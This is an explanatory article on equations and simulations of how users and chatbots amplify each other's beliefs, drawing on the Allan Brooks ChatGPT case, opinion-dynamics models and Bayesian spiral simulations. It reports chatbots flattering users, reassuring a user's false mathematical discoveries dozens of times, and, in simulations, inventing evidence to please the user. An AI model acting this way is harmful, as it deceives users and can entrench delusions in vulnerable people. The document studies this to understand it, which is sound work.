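# Models and simulations of how people and AI chatbots amplify each other's beliefs

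## What is mutual belief amplification between a person and a chatbot?

Belief amplification occurs when two parties strengthen a belief by each responding to the other's expression of it. For example, two friends who share a suspicion can make each other more convinced of it over an evening. Since 2025, researchers have studied whether this also happens between a person and a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that uses a large language model to write its replies. They have built models of the exchange to work out when the amplification would grow out of control.

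In a well-documented case from May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, in some 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He had no history of mental illness. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later ran OpenAI's classifiers over the transcript. Futurism reported that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement".

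The main hypothesis about such cases is that the risk comes from the interaction between the person and the chatbot, and that neither would produce it alone. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, make this argument in *Technological folie à deux* (2026). People give too much weight to information that fits what they already think (confirmation bias), reason their way to comforting conclusions, and readily attribute minds to machines. Chatbots tend to agree, to adopt whatever role the conversation suggests, and to write with the same fluent confidence whether or not the content is accurate. So a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, the user comes back surer, and the chatbot bases its next reply partly on that surer message. The title borrows psychiatry's old name for a delusion that two people in a close relationship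 share and reinforce. The comparison is to the structure of that relationship, since a chatbot does not literally share a delusion. *Speaking to no one* points out that psychiatry has largely abandoned the term.

Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative, and a more ordinary explanation fits the same anecdotes. People have incorporated radio and television into their delusions without those technologies being the cause, and a user's delusions might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. In that case, the chatbot would only be repeating the user's beliefs, and there would be no feedback loop. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compare the two explanations and note that the obvious test, an experiment that manipulates the chatbot and watches for delusions, would be unethical. This partly explains why the field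 relies so heavily on models.

### The four links of the loop

Mehta and colleagues break the loop into four links, and the Brooks case supplies an illustration of each.

- **Chatbot to user** (they call it belief reinforcement). ChatGPT called an offhand remark of Brooks's about mathematics "incredibly insightful", and Brooks, encouraged, began trying out theories on it.
- **User to chatbot** (belief mirroring). When Brooks mused that numbers might change over time, ChatGPT's replies took up the idea and soon had a name for it.
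- **User to the user's own later messages** (belief entrenchment). When Google's chatbot Gemini finally put the odds of his discovery near zero, Brooks was unwilling to accept it and kept arguing, as Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, recounts.
- **Chatbot to the chatbot's own later messages** (self-consistency maintenance). Brooks then carried Gemini's objections back to ChatGPT, which at first defended its earlier claims.

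An anecdote can illustrate the links but can't separate their effects. Brooks's stubbornness with Gemini may have come as much from three weeks of ChatGPT's reassurance as from anything in his own earlier messages. Separating the two influences requires fitting a statistical model to many messages.

Each link has a strength and a duration. Mehta and colleagues find that influence accumulates when it lasts longer than the gap between one delusional message and the next, and that otherwise the system damps itself. Suppose each message endorsing the false idea adds 1 unit of influence, and half of the total fades before the next such message. The total then climbs from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. If nine-tenths fades each time, the total levels off at about 1.1.

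### Why a chatbot has a state at all

A user can influence a chatbot's replies through the transcript of their chat, even though the language model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, do not change during the chat. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *Technological folie à deux*, explain that on every turn the model receives the entire conversation history, together with any standing instructions from the company or the user. Brooks's enthusiasm on the first day and ChatGPT's praise of it were therefore both inputs to the replies that followed. Some products also have a memory that carries over between chats. OpenAI had introduced one for ChatGPT a few months before Brooks asked about pi, so even a new conversation could draw on earlier ones. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the Brooks transcript, compared chatbots to improvising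 actors who build on the scene so far.

The New York Times reporters ran a small test of this by giving excerpts of the conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, to two other chatbots, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asking for the next reply. Wherever the excerpt began, both continued much as ChatGPT had. These were only a few trials by journalists, but they suggest that much of ChatGPT's behaviour came from the preceding conversation rather than a quirk of one product. The reporters also attribute Gemini's later candour with Brooks to the lack of earlier conversation, since it received the whole story in a single message. That can't be the whole explanation, because leading questions can slant even a short conversation. In Milton's account, Brooks had consulted Gemini once before, with leading questions, and had received a comparison to Einstein. The second time, he described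 the matter neutrally, as a hypothetical.

In this literature, a chatbot's "belief" means only what its text expresses. Dohnány and colleagues use the word as shorthand for a capacity to play the part of someone who holds the belief, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the model. Researchers who work from chat logs likewise see only what users wrote, which may be more or less than what those users thought.

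### Sycophancy, log-odds and loop gain

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user has expressed, whether or not it is true. It is usually attributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people score sample replies and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more replies like those that score well. Raters, like people in general, enjoy being told they are right. If they prefer the more flattering of two equally accurate replies 55 times in 100, then over many thousands of comparisons the training will push the model towards flattery, even though nobody asked for it. Dohnány and colleagues describe this as a case of proxy failure, because the model is trained to earn high ratings, which are only a stand-in for what is good for the user in the long run.

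*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) quantifies a chatbot's sycophancy as the probability that any given reply aims to please the user instead of reporting impartially. As a rough guide, the paper cites measurements from 2025 that put this probability at 50% to 70% for the leading models of the time.

Most of these models measure the strength of a belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is 0 on this scale, 73% is 1, 88% is 2, and 99% is about 4.6. Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up. An observation that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false always adds about 1.1. Three such observations, each independent of the others, take a person from 50% to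 75%, then to 90%, then to about 96%, with a smaller gain in probability each time.

Positive feedback means that a change returns around the loop in the same direction it started. Suppose a user who is 50% confident in a claim reads an article that adds 1 unit of log-odds, raising their confidence to 73%, and then tells the chatbot. The chatbot's expressed agreement rises by 0.8 units for every unit the user's confidence rises, and the user's confidence rises by 0.5 units for every unit the chatbot's agreement rises. The original unit therefore returns as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This product is the loop gain, the factor by which a small change in belief is multiplied after passing once through the other party and back. On the next pass, the 0.4 returns as 0.16. If nothing wears off between passes, the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 units, and the user settles at 84%.

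If the loop gain is above 1, each return is larger than the one before and the sum grows without limit. A chatbot that disagrees with the person would make the gain negative, so the loop would cancel part of the original push.

| Loop gain | After the article | After one pass | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 80% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
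| 1.2 | 73% | 90% | 97% | 99.5% | certainty |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the outcome depends on whether the gain is above or below 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the claim is true or false, so the same loop would also make a user certain of a true claim.

### Amplification, persistence, runaway growth and clinical delusion

Discussions of "AI psychosis" often fail to distinguish these four. The user in the middle row of the table has undergone amplification, because the loop raised their confidence from 73% to 84%, where it stopped. Persistence is how long the 84% lasts. It might be gone by the next morning or stay unchanged for a year, but how long it lasts doesn't show whether confidence grew. Runaway amplification is the bottom row, where confidence keeps rising without new outside evidence until it is near certainty or reaches some other stable extreme.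 A real chatbot's agreement has a limit, so in more realistic models the growth levels off. Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence of another. For example, a transcript in which both parties repeat a false idea for weeks shows persistence, but not necessarily amplification.

Clinical delusion is distinct from belief amplification. Mehta and colleagues note that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that clinically significant ones involve greater preoccupation, conviction and distress. Log-odds measure conviction at best. A person can be 99% sure of a worthless theorem without being preoccupied or distressed by it, and another can come to the chatbot with a fully formed delusion, which leaves nothing to amplify. Clinicians can disagree even when they have a great deal of material. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of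 pages of the Brooks chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Even the psychiatric literature uses the label "AI psychosis" loosely. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, apply it to cases in which intensive chatbot use is associated with delusional thinking, which leaves the direction of causation open.

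The other common term, "delusional spiral", means a conversation in which confidence in a false belief keeps growing. Each research group sets its own threshold. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim within a set number of exchanges.

### Four kinds of model

The simplest models are equations that represent the user's belief and the chatbot's agreement as two numbers, with a rule for how each changes in response to the other. The table above is about the smallest possible example. Modelers assume the rules and coefficients, and can then derive the exact condition under which belief keeps growing.

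Bayesian simulations, such as that of Chandra and colleagues, model the user as a reasoner instead of using coefficients. The simulated user updates their belief after each reply according to the laws of probability, and the chatbot panders at a fixed rate. Which facts turn up and which opinion the user voices are partly random, so the researchers run thousands of conversations and count how many end badly. The simulated user is ideally rational. Nobody supposes that real users are, but the idea is that if even this user can go wrong, ordinary people can hardly count on being safer.

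In a third approach, a language model writes the human side of the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues, for instance, had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot. The chatbot's replies are then real model output instead of the result of a formula, but the method assumes that a language model told to act suspicious changes its mind roughly as a suspicious person would. The researchers concede that their simulation can show little about human thinking.

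Statistical models start from real conversations. Mehta and colleagues obtained about 390,000 messages from 19 people, had a language model label whether each message endorsed a delusion, and estimated how much earlier endorsements by each side raise the log-odds that the next message endorses one. This approach assumes that the labels are correct and fully capture the user's history. It also infers influence when one party's messages help predict the other's. If a run of sleepless nights kept making the user's messages more delusional and the chatbot merely echoed them, the logs could look much the same as if the chatbot had influenced the user.

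## What do older models of opinion change say about a two-party loop?

Sociologists and statisticians have been writing equations for how people change one another's minds since the 1950s, in a field called opinion dynamics. The models usually describe a crowd, but the same rules work for a group of two, such as a user and a chatbot. In the classic models, neither party can become more certain than the surer of the two was at the start. They are therefore useful for working out what a model must add for beliefs to escalate further.

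### Averaging rules

Morris DeGroot published the best-known rule in 1974. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of everybody's current opinions, their own included. For a user and a chatbot, it comes to:

user next = (1 − p) × user + p × bot

bot next = q × user + (1 − q) × bot

Here p is the fraction of the gap between user and chatbot that the user closes on each turn, and q is the fraction the chatbot closes. Suppose the user starts at a log-odds of 1 (73% confident) and the chatbot at 0 (undecided), with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. The gap shrinks by 30% a turn, and the two converge on 0.67, or 66%. Even though the chatbot moves twice as far as the user, as one might expect of a sycophantic chatbot, the user ends up less confident than before.

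Real groups often go on disagreeing, which DeGroot's rule has trouble explaining. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept the averaging but let each person's starting opinion go on pulling at them. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, give the version that is now standard:

user next = g × user's starting opinion + (1 − g) × (weighted average of user and bot)

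The number g, between 0 and 1, measures stubbornness, and the chatbot follows a rule of the same form with its own g. With the same starting points, and with each party's average consisting only of the other's opinion, a user with a g of 0.5 and a chatbot with a g of 0.2 settle at 0.83 and 0.67 (70% and 66%). If the chatbot never moves, the user closes a fixed proportion of the initial gap, whatever its size.

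Bounded-confidence models add a limit to tolerance: people ignore opinions too far from their own. In the version of Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold d, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other, where μ is at most 0.5:

user next = user + μ × (bot − user)

bot next = bot + μ × (user − bot)

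If the gap is wider than d, neither opinion changes. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, everyone instead updates at once, each moving to the unweighted average of all opinions within range. Two parties therefore meet halfway in a single step if they are within range of each other, and otherwise never move. In a crowd, the outcome depends heavily on the range. Starting from 625 random opinions between 0 and 1, a range of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 brought everyone to agreement. The two camps lay well inside the original spread because people at the extremes had neighbours on only one side and drifted inwards.

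Under these rules, neither party's opinion can move outside the range of the pair's starting opinions. If the weights are zero or more and add up to 1, a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs. So if the surer party starts at 73%, neither can exceed 73% after any number of turns. Friedkin and Johnsen's extra term doesn't change this, because it only brings back a starting opinion, which is already in that range. Allan Brooks began with a question about pi and no theory of his own. If the chatbot is equally uncommitted, no choice of averaging weights can bring a user like him to near certainty.

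The original 1990 equation could move opinions outside their starting range, because it applied a free multiplier to the whole average. With the multiplier at 1.2, two people who both start at 0.5 end at 0.6. But the multiplier only rescales the final opinions by a fixed factor, and the standard version drops it.

### Ingredients that amplify

In 1964, Abelson, a pioneer of the field, was puzzled that nearly every such model ended in universal agreement. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community instead (quoted in Hegselmann and Krause). Bounded confidence is one answer, but it only keeps people apart. For them to become more extreme, the model must have them react differently to what they hear.

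*Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), describes three basic reactions to a message. Under assimilation, a person moves towards the message, and under distancing they move away from it. Under directional updating, they move towards the message's side of the neutral point, however sure they already are. Suppose a user who is 88% confident in an idea hears from a chatbot that it is "quite plausible". Assimilation would lower the user's confidence a little. Directional updating would raise it, because the user treats the remark as one more argument in favour. Psychologists have observed a similar effect in deliberating groups, whose members tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned.

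Directional updating is the only one of these reactions that is self-reinforcing. It moves a person who hears their own opinion repeated further in the same direction, whereas assimilation and distancing would leave them where they are. A sycophantic chatbot often repeats the user's opinion, so its effect depends heavily on which reaction real users have. That reaction is easy to misidentify from observation, because assimilation and directional updating both predict a rise in confidence when the chatbot is surer than the user. When the chatbot agrees less strongly than the user does, assimilation predicts a fall and directional updating still predicts a rise. Even then, a rise could come from distancing, with the user moving away from the chatbot's lukewarm answer.

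Echo-chamber models usually combine reinforcement with selection, meaning that people seek out like-minded partners or a feed shows them content they already agree with. In many of these models, the network or feed also changes as opinions change. Similar people form ties, the ties make them more similar, and their ties to everyone else lapse. If people only average their opinions with those of others, neither selection nor a changing network pushes opinions past their starting range. Both matter because they keep exposing people to agreement, which then reinforces their opinions.

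Coarse messages can also amplify beliefs. Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026), in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, simulated 512 agents trying to track a fact that kept switching between +1 and −1. Each agent averaged its own noisy observation with its neighbours' messages. When agents shared their exact estimates, putting too much weight on neighbours reduced accuracy gradually. When they could send only a yes or a no, accuracy collapsed abruptly once that weight passed a critical value, and the group locked into one answer regardless of the evidence. Much the same happened when agents attended only to the strongest messages.

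Suppose two parties are both saying yes (+1), the true answer has changed to no (−1), and each gives the other's message 1.5 times the weight of its own observation. Each party's new estimate is (−1 + 1.5)/2.5 = 0.2. Both send this hesitant yes as a full yes, so their estimates stay at 0.2 indefinitely. If they sent 0.2 instead, the next estimate would be −0.28, and later estimates would continue toward −1. The amplification comes from rounding a hesitant yes up to a full one. A chatbot that responds to a tentative idea with unqualified praise would have a similar effect.

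### An echo-chamber model and its threshold

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, put reinforcement, selection and a changing network into one model. Each person i has an opinion xᵢ, whose sign gives the side they are on and whose size gives their conviction. It changes according to:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(α xⱼ)

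The left side is the rate of change of person i's opinion. The term −xᵢ makes the opinion fade towards neutral when nobody is influencing it. The sum runs over everyone else, and Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if person j is influencing person i at time t and 0 otherwise. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so each contact pulls the opinion towards their own side, and the pull grows with the contact's conviction up to a ceiling. K sets the overall strength of social influence. A higher α means that even moderate opinions have a strong influence, which Baumann and colleagues interpret as a more controversial topic. Another parameter, β, controls selection. The higher it is, the more people prefer contacts with opinions close to their own.

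In the simulations, 1,000 people started with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1, and K was 3. With α at 0.05, everyone drifted to neutral. With α at 3 and no selection, the whole population moved to one side, far outside the starting range. With α at 3 and strong selection (β = 3), the population split into two opposed, extreme camps. So at the higher α, people became extreme with or without selection, and selection determined whether they formed one camp or two.

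For the case without selection, there is a formula for the value of α at which neutrality stops being stable:

critical α ≈ 1 / [K × (1 + r) × n × a]

Here n is the number of people an active person contacts (10 in the simulations), a is the average level of activity, and r is the chance that influence also flows back to the person who made the contact (0.5). When opinions are near neutral, tanh(αx) is almost equal to αx, so each influence on a person adds K × α times the other party's opinion. The average number of influences on a person at any moment is (1 + r) × n × a. The product of K × α and this average is the loop gain relative to the rate at which opinions fade, and opinions grow when it exceeds 1. Average activity in the simulations is about 0.041, which puts the critical α at about 0.54 when K is 3. The simulations used two values of α, 0.05 and 3, which are well below and well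 above the critical value.

For two parties in permanent contact, the sum has a single term, and the condition becomes K × α > 1. If K and α are both 3, a pair that starts even slightly on the same side rises to a conviction of about 3 and stops, because the push has reached its maximum. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) derives a similar critical threshold for sycophantic feedback from a chatbot.

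Baumann and colleagues compared their model with Twitter debates about abortion, gun control and Obamacare. The model reproduced two patterns in the data: more active users held more extreme opinions, and users tended to be connected to people on their own side. But the match is only qualitative, and the model assumes that activity makes people extreme by exposing them to more reinforcement. On Twitter, people with extreme views may simply post more. Similarly, if a study found that heavy chatbot users hold stranger beliefs, we couldn't tell from that alone whether chatbot use led to the beliefs or people with such beliefs use chatbots more.

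### A linear loop for two

A simpler pair of equations shows where the boundary between settling and runaway growth lies:

user next = s × user + c × bot

bot next = m × user + k × bot

Opinions are measured in log-odds. Each turn, the user keeps a share s of their confidence and gains c for each unit of the chatbot's agreement. The chatbot keeps a share k of its agreement and gains m for each unit of the user's confidence. Both s and k are below 1, so either party's belief would fade without the other's support.

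Imagine holding the chatbot's agreement fixed at 1 unit. The user gains c each turn and loses a fraction 1 − s of what they have, and so settles at c/(1 − s). In the same way, a user held at 1 unit brings the chatbot to m/(1 − k). The loop gain, counting all the lingering effects, is the product of the two, c × m / [(1 − s)(1 − k)]. Belief grows without limit if this is more than 1, in other words if:

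c × m > (1 − s)(1 − k)

DeGroot's rule puts the pair exactly on the boundary. Its weights add up to 1, so c equals 1 − s, m equals 1 − k, and the two sides are equal. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, the weights on current opinions add up to less than 1, which puts the pair below the boundary. Belief would then fade away without the pull of the starting opinions.

The table follows a user who starts at 73% with an undecided chatbot. It again uses invented numbers, with s = 0.9, k = 0.8, m = 0.2 and three values of c.

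| c | Loop gain | Start | Turn 5 | Turn 20 | Turn 50 | Turn 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 73% | 66% | 58% | 53% | 51% |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 73% | 67% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 73% | 69% | 76% | 94% | 99.4% |

The middle row is the DeGroot pair from earlier. When c rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the pair's log-odds, after some initial adjustment, grow by about 3% a turn, doubling roughly every 23 turns. The user's confidence passes 99% on turn 67.

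At turn 5, all three users are less confident than when they started, and their confidence differs by only three percentage points. The chatbot in the bottom row does not yet agree with the user, so it is still keeping the user's confidence down. A researcher who stopped the experiment after five turns could easily conclude that this chatbot was a moderating influence.

In the bottom row, the user's weights add up to 1.05. One interpretation is that the user counts the chatbot's agreement partly as new evidence, even though much of it repeats what they wrote. A perfectly rational user who knew this would discount the agreement, but Chandra and colleagues' simulations show that such a user can still go wrong. The equations are symmetrical, so a user who started at 27% would become just as certain that the idea was false. Because the equations put no ceiling on the chatbot's agreement, they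 can describe only the early part of a spiral.

### Fitting the rules to language models

In 2026 several groups tested whether conversations among language models follow the classic rules. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss a made-up question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. Each copy started with a different attitude, from strongly positive to strongly negative. A separate program scored the sentiment of every message, and the researchers estimated the weights that best predicted the next round's scores.

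DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.009. Mistral Large had the worst fit, with an error of 1.10. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version, the models gave between 82% and 98% of the weight to the group's current opinions and the rest to their own starting opinion. The models were very easily swayed, but the prompt had told them to combine the others' messages with their previous opinions. That is close to telling them to average, so a good fit may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

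Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found much less social influence. They put 30 agents on random networks to argue about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. DeGroot's rule predicted the results poorly, and adding stubbornness or a preference for like-minded neighbours hardly helped. What helped was a constant pull towards one opinion that all the agents shared, which cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. (Gemma 3 on climate change was the exception, because the simpler rule already fitted well.)

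| | Weight in the fitted rule |
|---|---|
| Agent's own current opinion | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Shared pull | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Neighbours' opinions | 0.004 to 0.17 |
| Agent's starting opinion | 0 to 0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted equation implies that a group whose members all start completely opposed (−1) would end up clearly in favour, at about 0.63. The group would move far outside its starting range with almost no influence between its members. In a conversation with one user, this pull could restrain or reinforce a shift in the user's opinion, depending on which view the model leans towards. Probine and colleagues caution that the pull may also reflect the prompts or the way they measured opinions.

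The two studies may disagree because their topics differ. A model presumably learned a position on vaccines in training, but it can't have learned one on Noah. A user's private theory is probably more like Noah, in which case a chatbot would have little to keep its position from shifting. But the prompts also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

More importantly for runaway belief, both studies required the weights to add up to 1. Such weights can't describe a growing loop, so the fits could not have detected one. Probine and colleagues cite two findings that hint that the models are missing something. In one 2026 study, interacting agents failed to reach the consensus that DeGroot's rule predicts, and in another, their opinions changed more sharply than Friedkin and Johnsen's rule allows.

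Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, instead imposed the rule. They stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model put the number into words, a second call to the model turned the words back into a number, and a formula updated the listeners' beliefs. When some of the 20 agents were stubborn, final beliefs closely matched Friedkin and Johnsen's predictions, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.93 and 0.99. Because the simulation already used a rule of this type, the result mainly shows that translating the numbers into language and back changes them little.

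The older models' predictions did not always hold in simulations with language models. When every agent could be persuaded, the group should have settled near its initial average of 0.50. Two OpenAI models ended at 0.50 and 0.44, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Each model tended to misread opinions in its own way, and when the errors all leaned in one direction, they compounded from round to round. The Llama group went from evenly balanced on average to 99% sure of one side, even though the update rule contained no reinforcement. Akbar and colleagues also prove that this rule can't produce a tipping point. When they raised the share of agents with fixed opinions from 5% to 40%, the majority shifted gradually, whereas experiments with people have found a critical mass.

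### Where the echo-chamber analogy breaks down

Echo-chamber models depend heavily on people choosing partners who already agree with them. A user and a chatbot don't need this selection, because the chatbot comes to agree with the user during the conversation. Its agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement within an online group. Members of a group may have read different things and have friends outside it, so their agreement reflects at least some independent information, and those friends can raise doubts. A chatbot has its training and sometimes a web search, but no outside contacts who might challenge an idea between messages.

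People also lose listeners as their views become stranger. Bounded confidence models represent this with a threshold of disagreement beyond which others stop engaging. A chatbot that answers every message has, in effect, no threshold. But if nothing carries over from earlier chats, a user can return it to its starting position by opening a new one. Models of human groups have no counterpart to this reset.

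A two-party model leaves out the other people in the user's life. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticizes earlier work on delusional spirals for assuming no outside influence on the user. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies AI as a channel between people instead of a conversation partner. In its model, people talk to one another through a biased AI system, and their exchanges amplify its bias.

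The linear loop gives a rough idea of how much the missing people could matter. Suppose the runaway pair from the table, with c at 0.15, is joined by a friend who always remains undecided. The user gives the friend's opinion a weight of 0.05 each turn, taken from the weight on their own previous opinion, so s falls from 0.9 to 0.85. Then (1 − s)(1 − k) rises from 0.02 to 0.03, which is exactly c × m, and the growth stops. The friend can have this effect just by staying unconvinced, without arguing against the idea. But if the user begins to avoid the friend because the chatbot is more agreeable, the friend's weight shrinks and the growth resumes.

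## Can a perfectly rational user be led to false certainty?

Chandra and colleagues model the user with Bayes' rule, the law of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence, instead of the linear loop's coefficients. Their user applies the rule without error. According to the title of their paper, sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spirals "even in ideal Bayesians". How far this is true depends on what the user assumes about the chatbot, because weighing evidence requires some view of how it reached you.

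### One round of the conversation

The conversation is about a single yes-or-no fact. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in every simulation they are safe. The user starts by giving each answer a 50% probability. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time and otherwise says that they are safe.
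2. The chatbot privately collects k pieces of data, with k = 2 in the simulations. Each piece points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of data. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, which means that it picks a piece at random and reports it accurately. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they have just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
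4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The loop runs through steps 1 and 3, since belief affects which opinion the user voices and that opinion affects the reply.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the falsehood passed 99% at any point. They describe these settings as arbitrary but plausible. A stricter threshold, or a user who starts closer to the truth, lowers all the rates but doesn't change how the conditions compare.

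### A user who trusts every reply

The first simulated user is naive. They take it for granted that π is 0, and nothing in the conversation can shake that assumption.

With an impartial chatbot, this user almost never spirals. The rate of spiraling rises with π and is significantly above the impartial baseline at every positive value tested, including 0.1. When π is 1, half of users become falsely certain. The replies then contain no information about vaccines, so the outcome depends on which opinion the user voices early on. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes how some users quickly learn the truth while others move away from it.

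A made-up reply is misleading whether or not it flatters the user, so Chandra and colleagues added a control chatbot that makes things up at the same rate π, but at random, without regard to what the user said. It also caused spirals, though significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every positive value of π. Since both chatbots make things up equally often, the difference must come from the sycophantic chatbot fitting its replies to what the user said.

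The sizes of these effects follow from the paper's settings, though the paper does not include this arithmetic. The naive user assumes that a message favouring the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is false (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each such message therefore multiplies their odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each message favouring the truth divides them by 1.5. Opposite messages cancel, so only the running difference between the two counts matters. A surplus of 11 messages for the falsehood gives odds of 86 to 1, and a surplus of 12 gives 130 to 1, which passes the 99-to-1 mark.

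An impartial chatbot sends 40% of its messages in the wrong direction and 60% in the right one. The chance that the wrong messages ever outnumber the right ones by 12 is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. Stopping at 100 rounds reduces this to about 0.7%.

The same method gives the chance of ever reaching 99% at other values of π, but it must account for the odds of each step now depending on the user's current belief. The table has separate columns for a chatbot that invents evidence and one restricted to true facts, which is discussed below. The "tipping belief" is the level of confidence in the falsehood above which that confidence tends to keep growing.

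| π | Inventing: tipping belief | Inventing: ever 99% sure of the falsehood | Truthful: tipping belief | Truthful: ever 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | none | 3% | none | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% |

These figures assume an endless conversation, so the simulated rates at 100 rounds should be somewhat lower, especially where π is small and belief moves slowly. A chatbot that invents half its replies at random, with the inventions split evenly between the two sides, would mislead 9% of naive users, compared with 31% for the sycophantic chatbot at the same π of 0.5.

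### When false certainty sustains itself

The tipping beliefs in the table come from a short formula. If the user's confidence in the falsehood is p, they voice it with probability p, and a sycophantic reply then supports it. An impartial reply supports it 40% of the time whatever the user says. So:

chance that a message favours the falsehood = 0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

Confidence in the falsehood tends to grow when this chance is above one half, which rearranges to:

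p > 0.4 + 0.1/π

At π = 0.5, the tipping point is a 60% belief in the falsehood. A single misleading message takes a user from 50% to 60%, and a second takes them past it. From then on, the chatbot gives them more support for the falsehood than for the truth, on average, and that support increases as they become more certain. Certainty of the truth is also self-sustaining, so the system is bistable.

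As π falls, the tipping belief rises, reaching 100% at π = 1/6. Below 1/6, no level of false belief sustains itself. When π is 0.1, a user who has just passed 99% confidence in the falsehood gets messages favouring it only 46% of the time, so their confidence tends to fall again. Given enough rounds, all these users end up believing the truth.

The paper's count of spirals does not show this change because it includes anyone who passes 99% at any point. A user briefly misled by bad luck counts the same as one who never recovers. At π = 0.1, the significant increase over the baseline consists entirely of temporary crossings, though the drift is so weak that many users would still be deluded after 100 rounds. Runaway amplification starts only at π = 1/6.

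The economists Rabin and Schrag found the same threshold in a model without a chatbot, in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). The model describes a person who gets honest signals about a yes-or-no question but has confirmation bias. They sometimes misread a signal that contradicts their current belief as support for it, without knowing that they do this. Otherwise, they are a perfect Bayesian. If the bias is strong enough, the person can become nearly certain of a falsehood and stay that way, even with infinite honest evidence.

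Suppose signals are right 60% of the time, and a person misreads a fraction q of the signals that contradict their belief as supporting it. If they are convinced of a falsehood, they see support for it in 0.4 + 0.6q of all signals, which is more than half when q is above 1/6. When the person is nearly certain, a chatbot's flattery at rate π has exactly the same effect as their own misreading at rate q.

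When the chatbot flatters and the user is also biased, false certainty sustains itself if (1 − π) × (1 − q) is less than 5/6. A chatbot that flatters 10% of the time is harmless in the long run to an unbiased user, and a user who misreads 10% of contrary evidence is safe with an impartial chatbot. Together they give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below 5/6 (0.833), so the two can sustain a delusion that neither could alone. This illustrates Dohnány and colleagues' hypothesis that the danger comes from the interaction.

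It also weakens one of Chandra and colleagues' conclusions, that we shouldn't regard delusional spiralling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Their simulations do show that spiralling doesn't require irrationality. But a biased user with an honest source can reach the same false certainty, and we can't tell from the outcome alone which kind of failure produced it.

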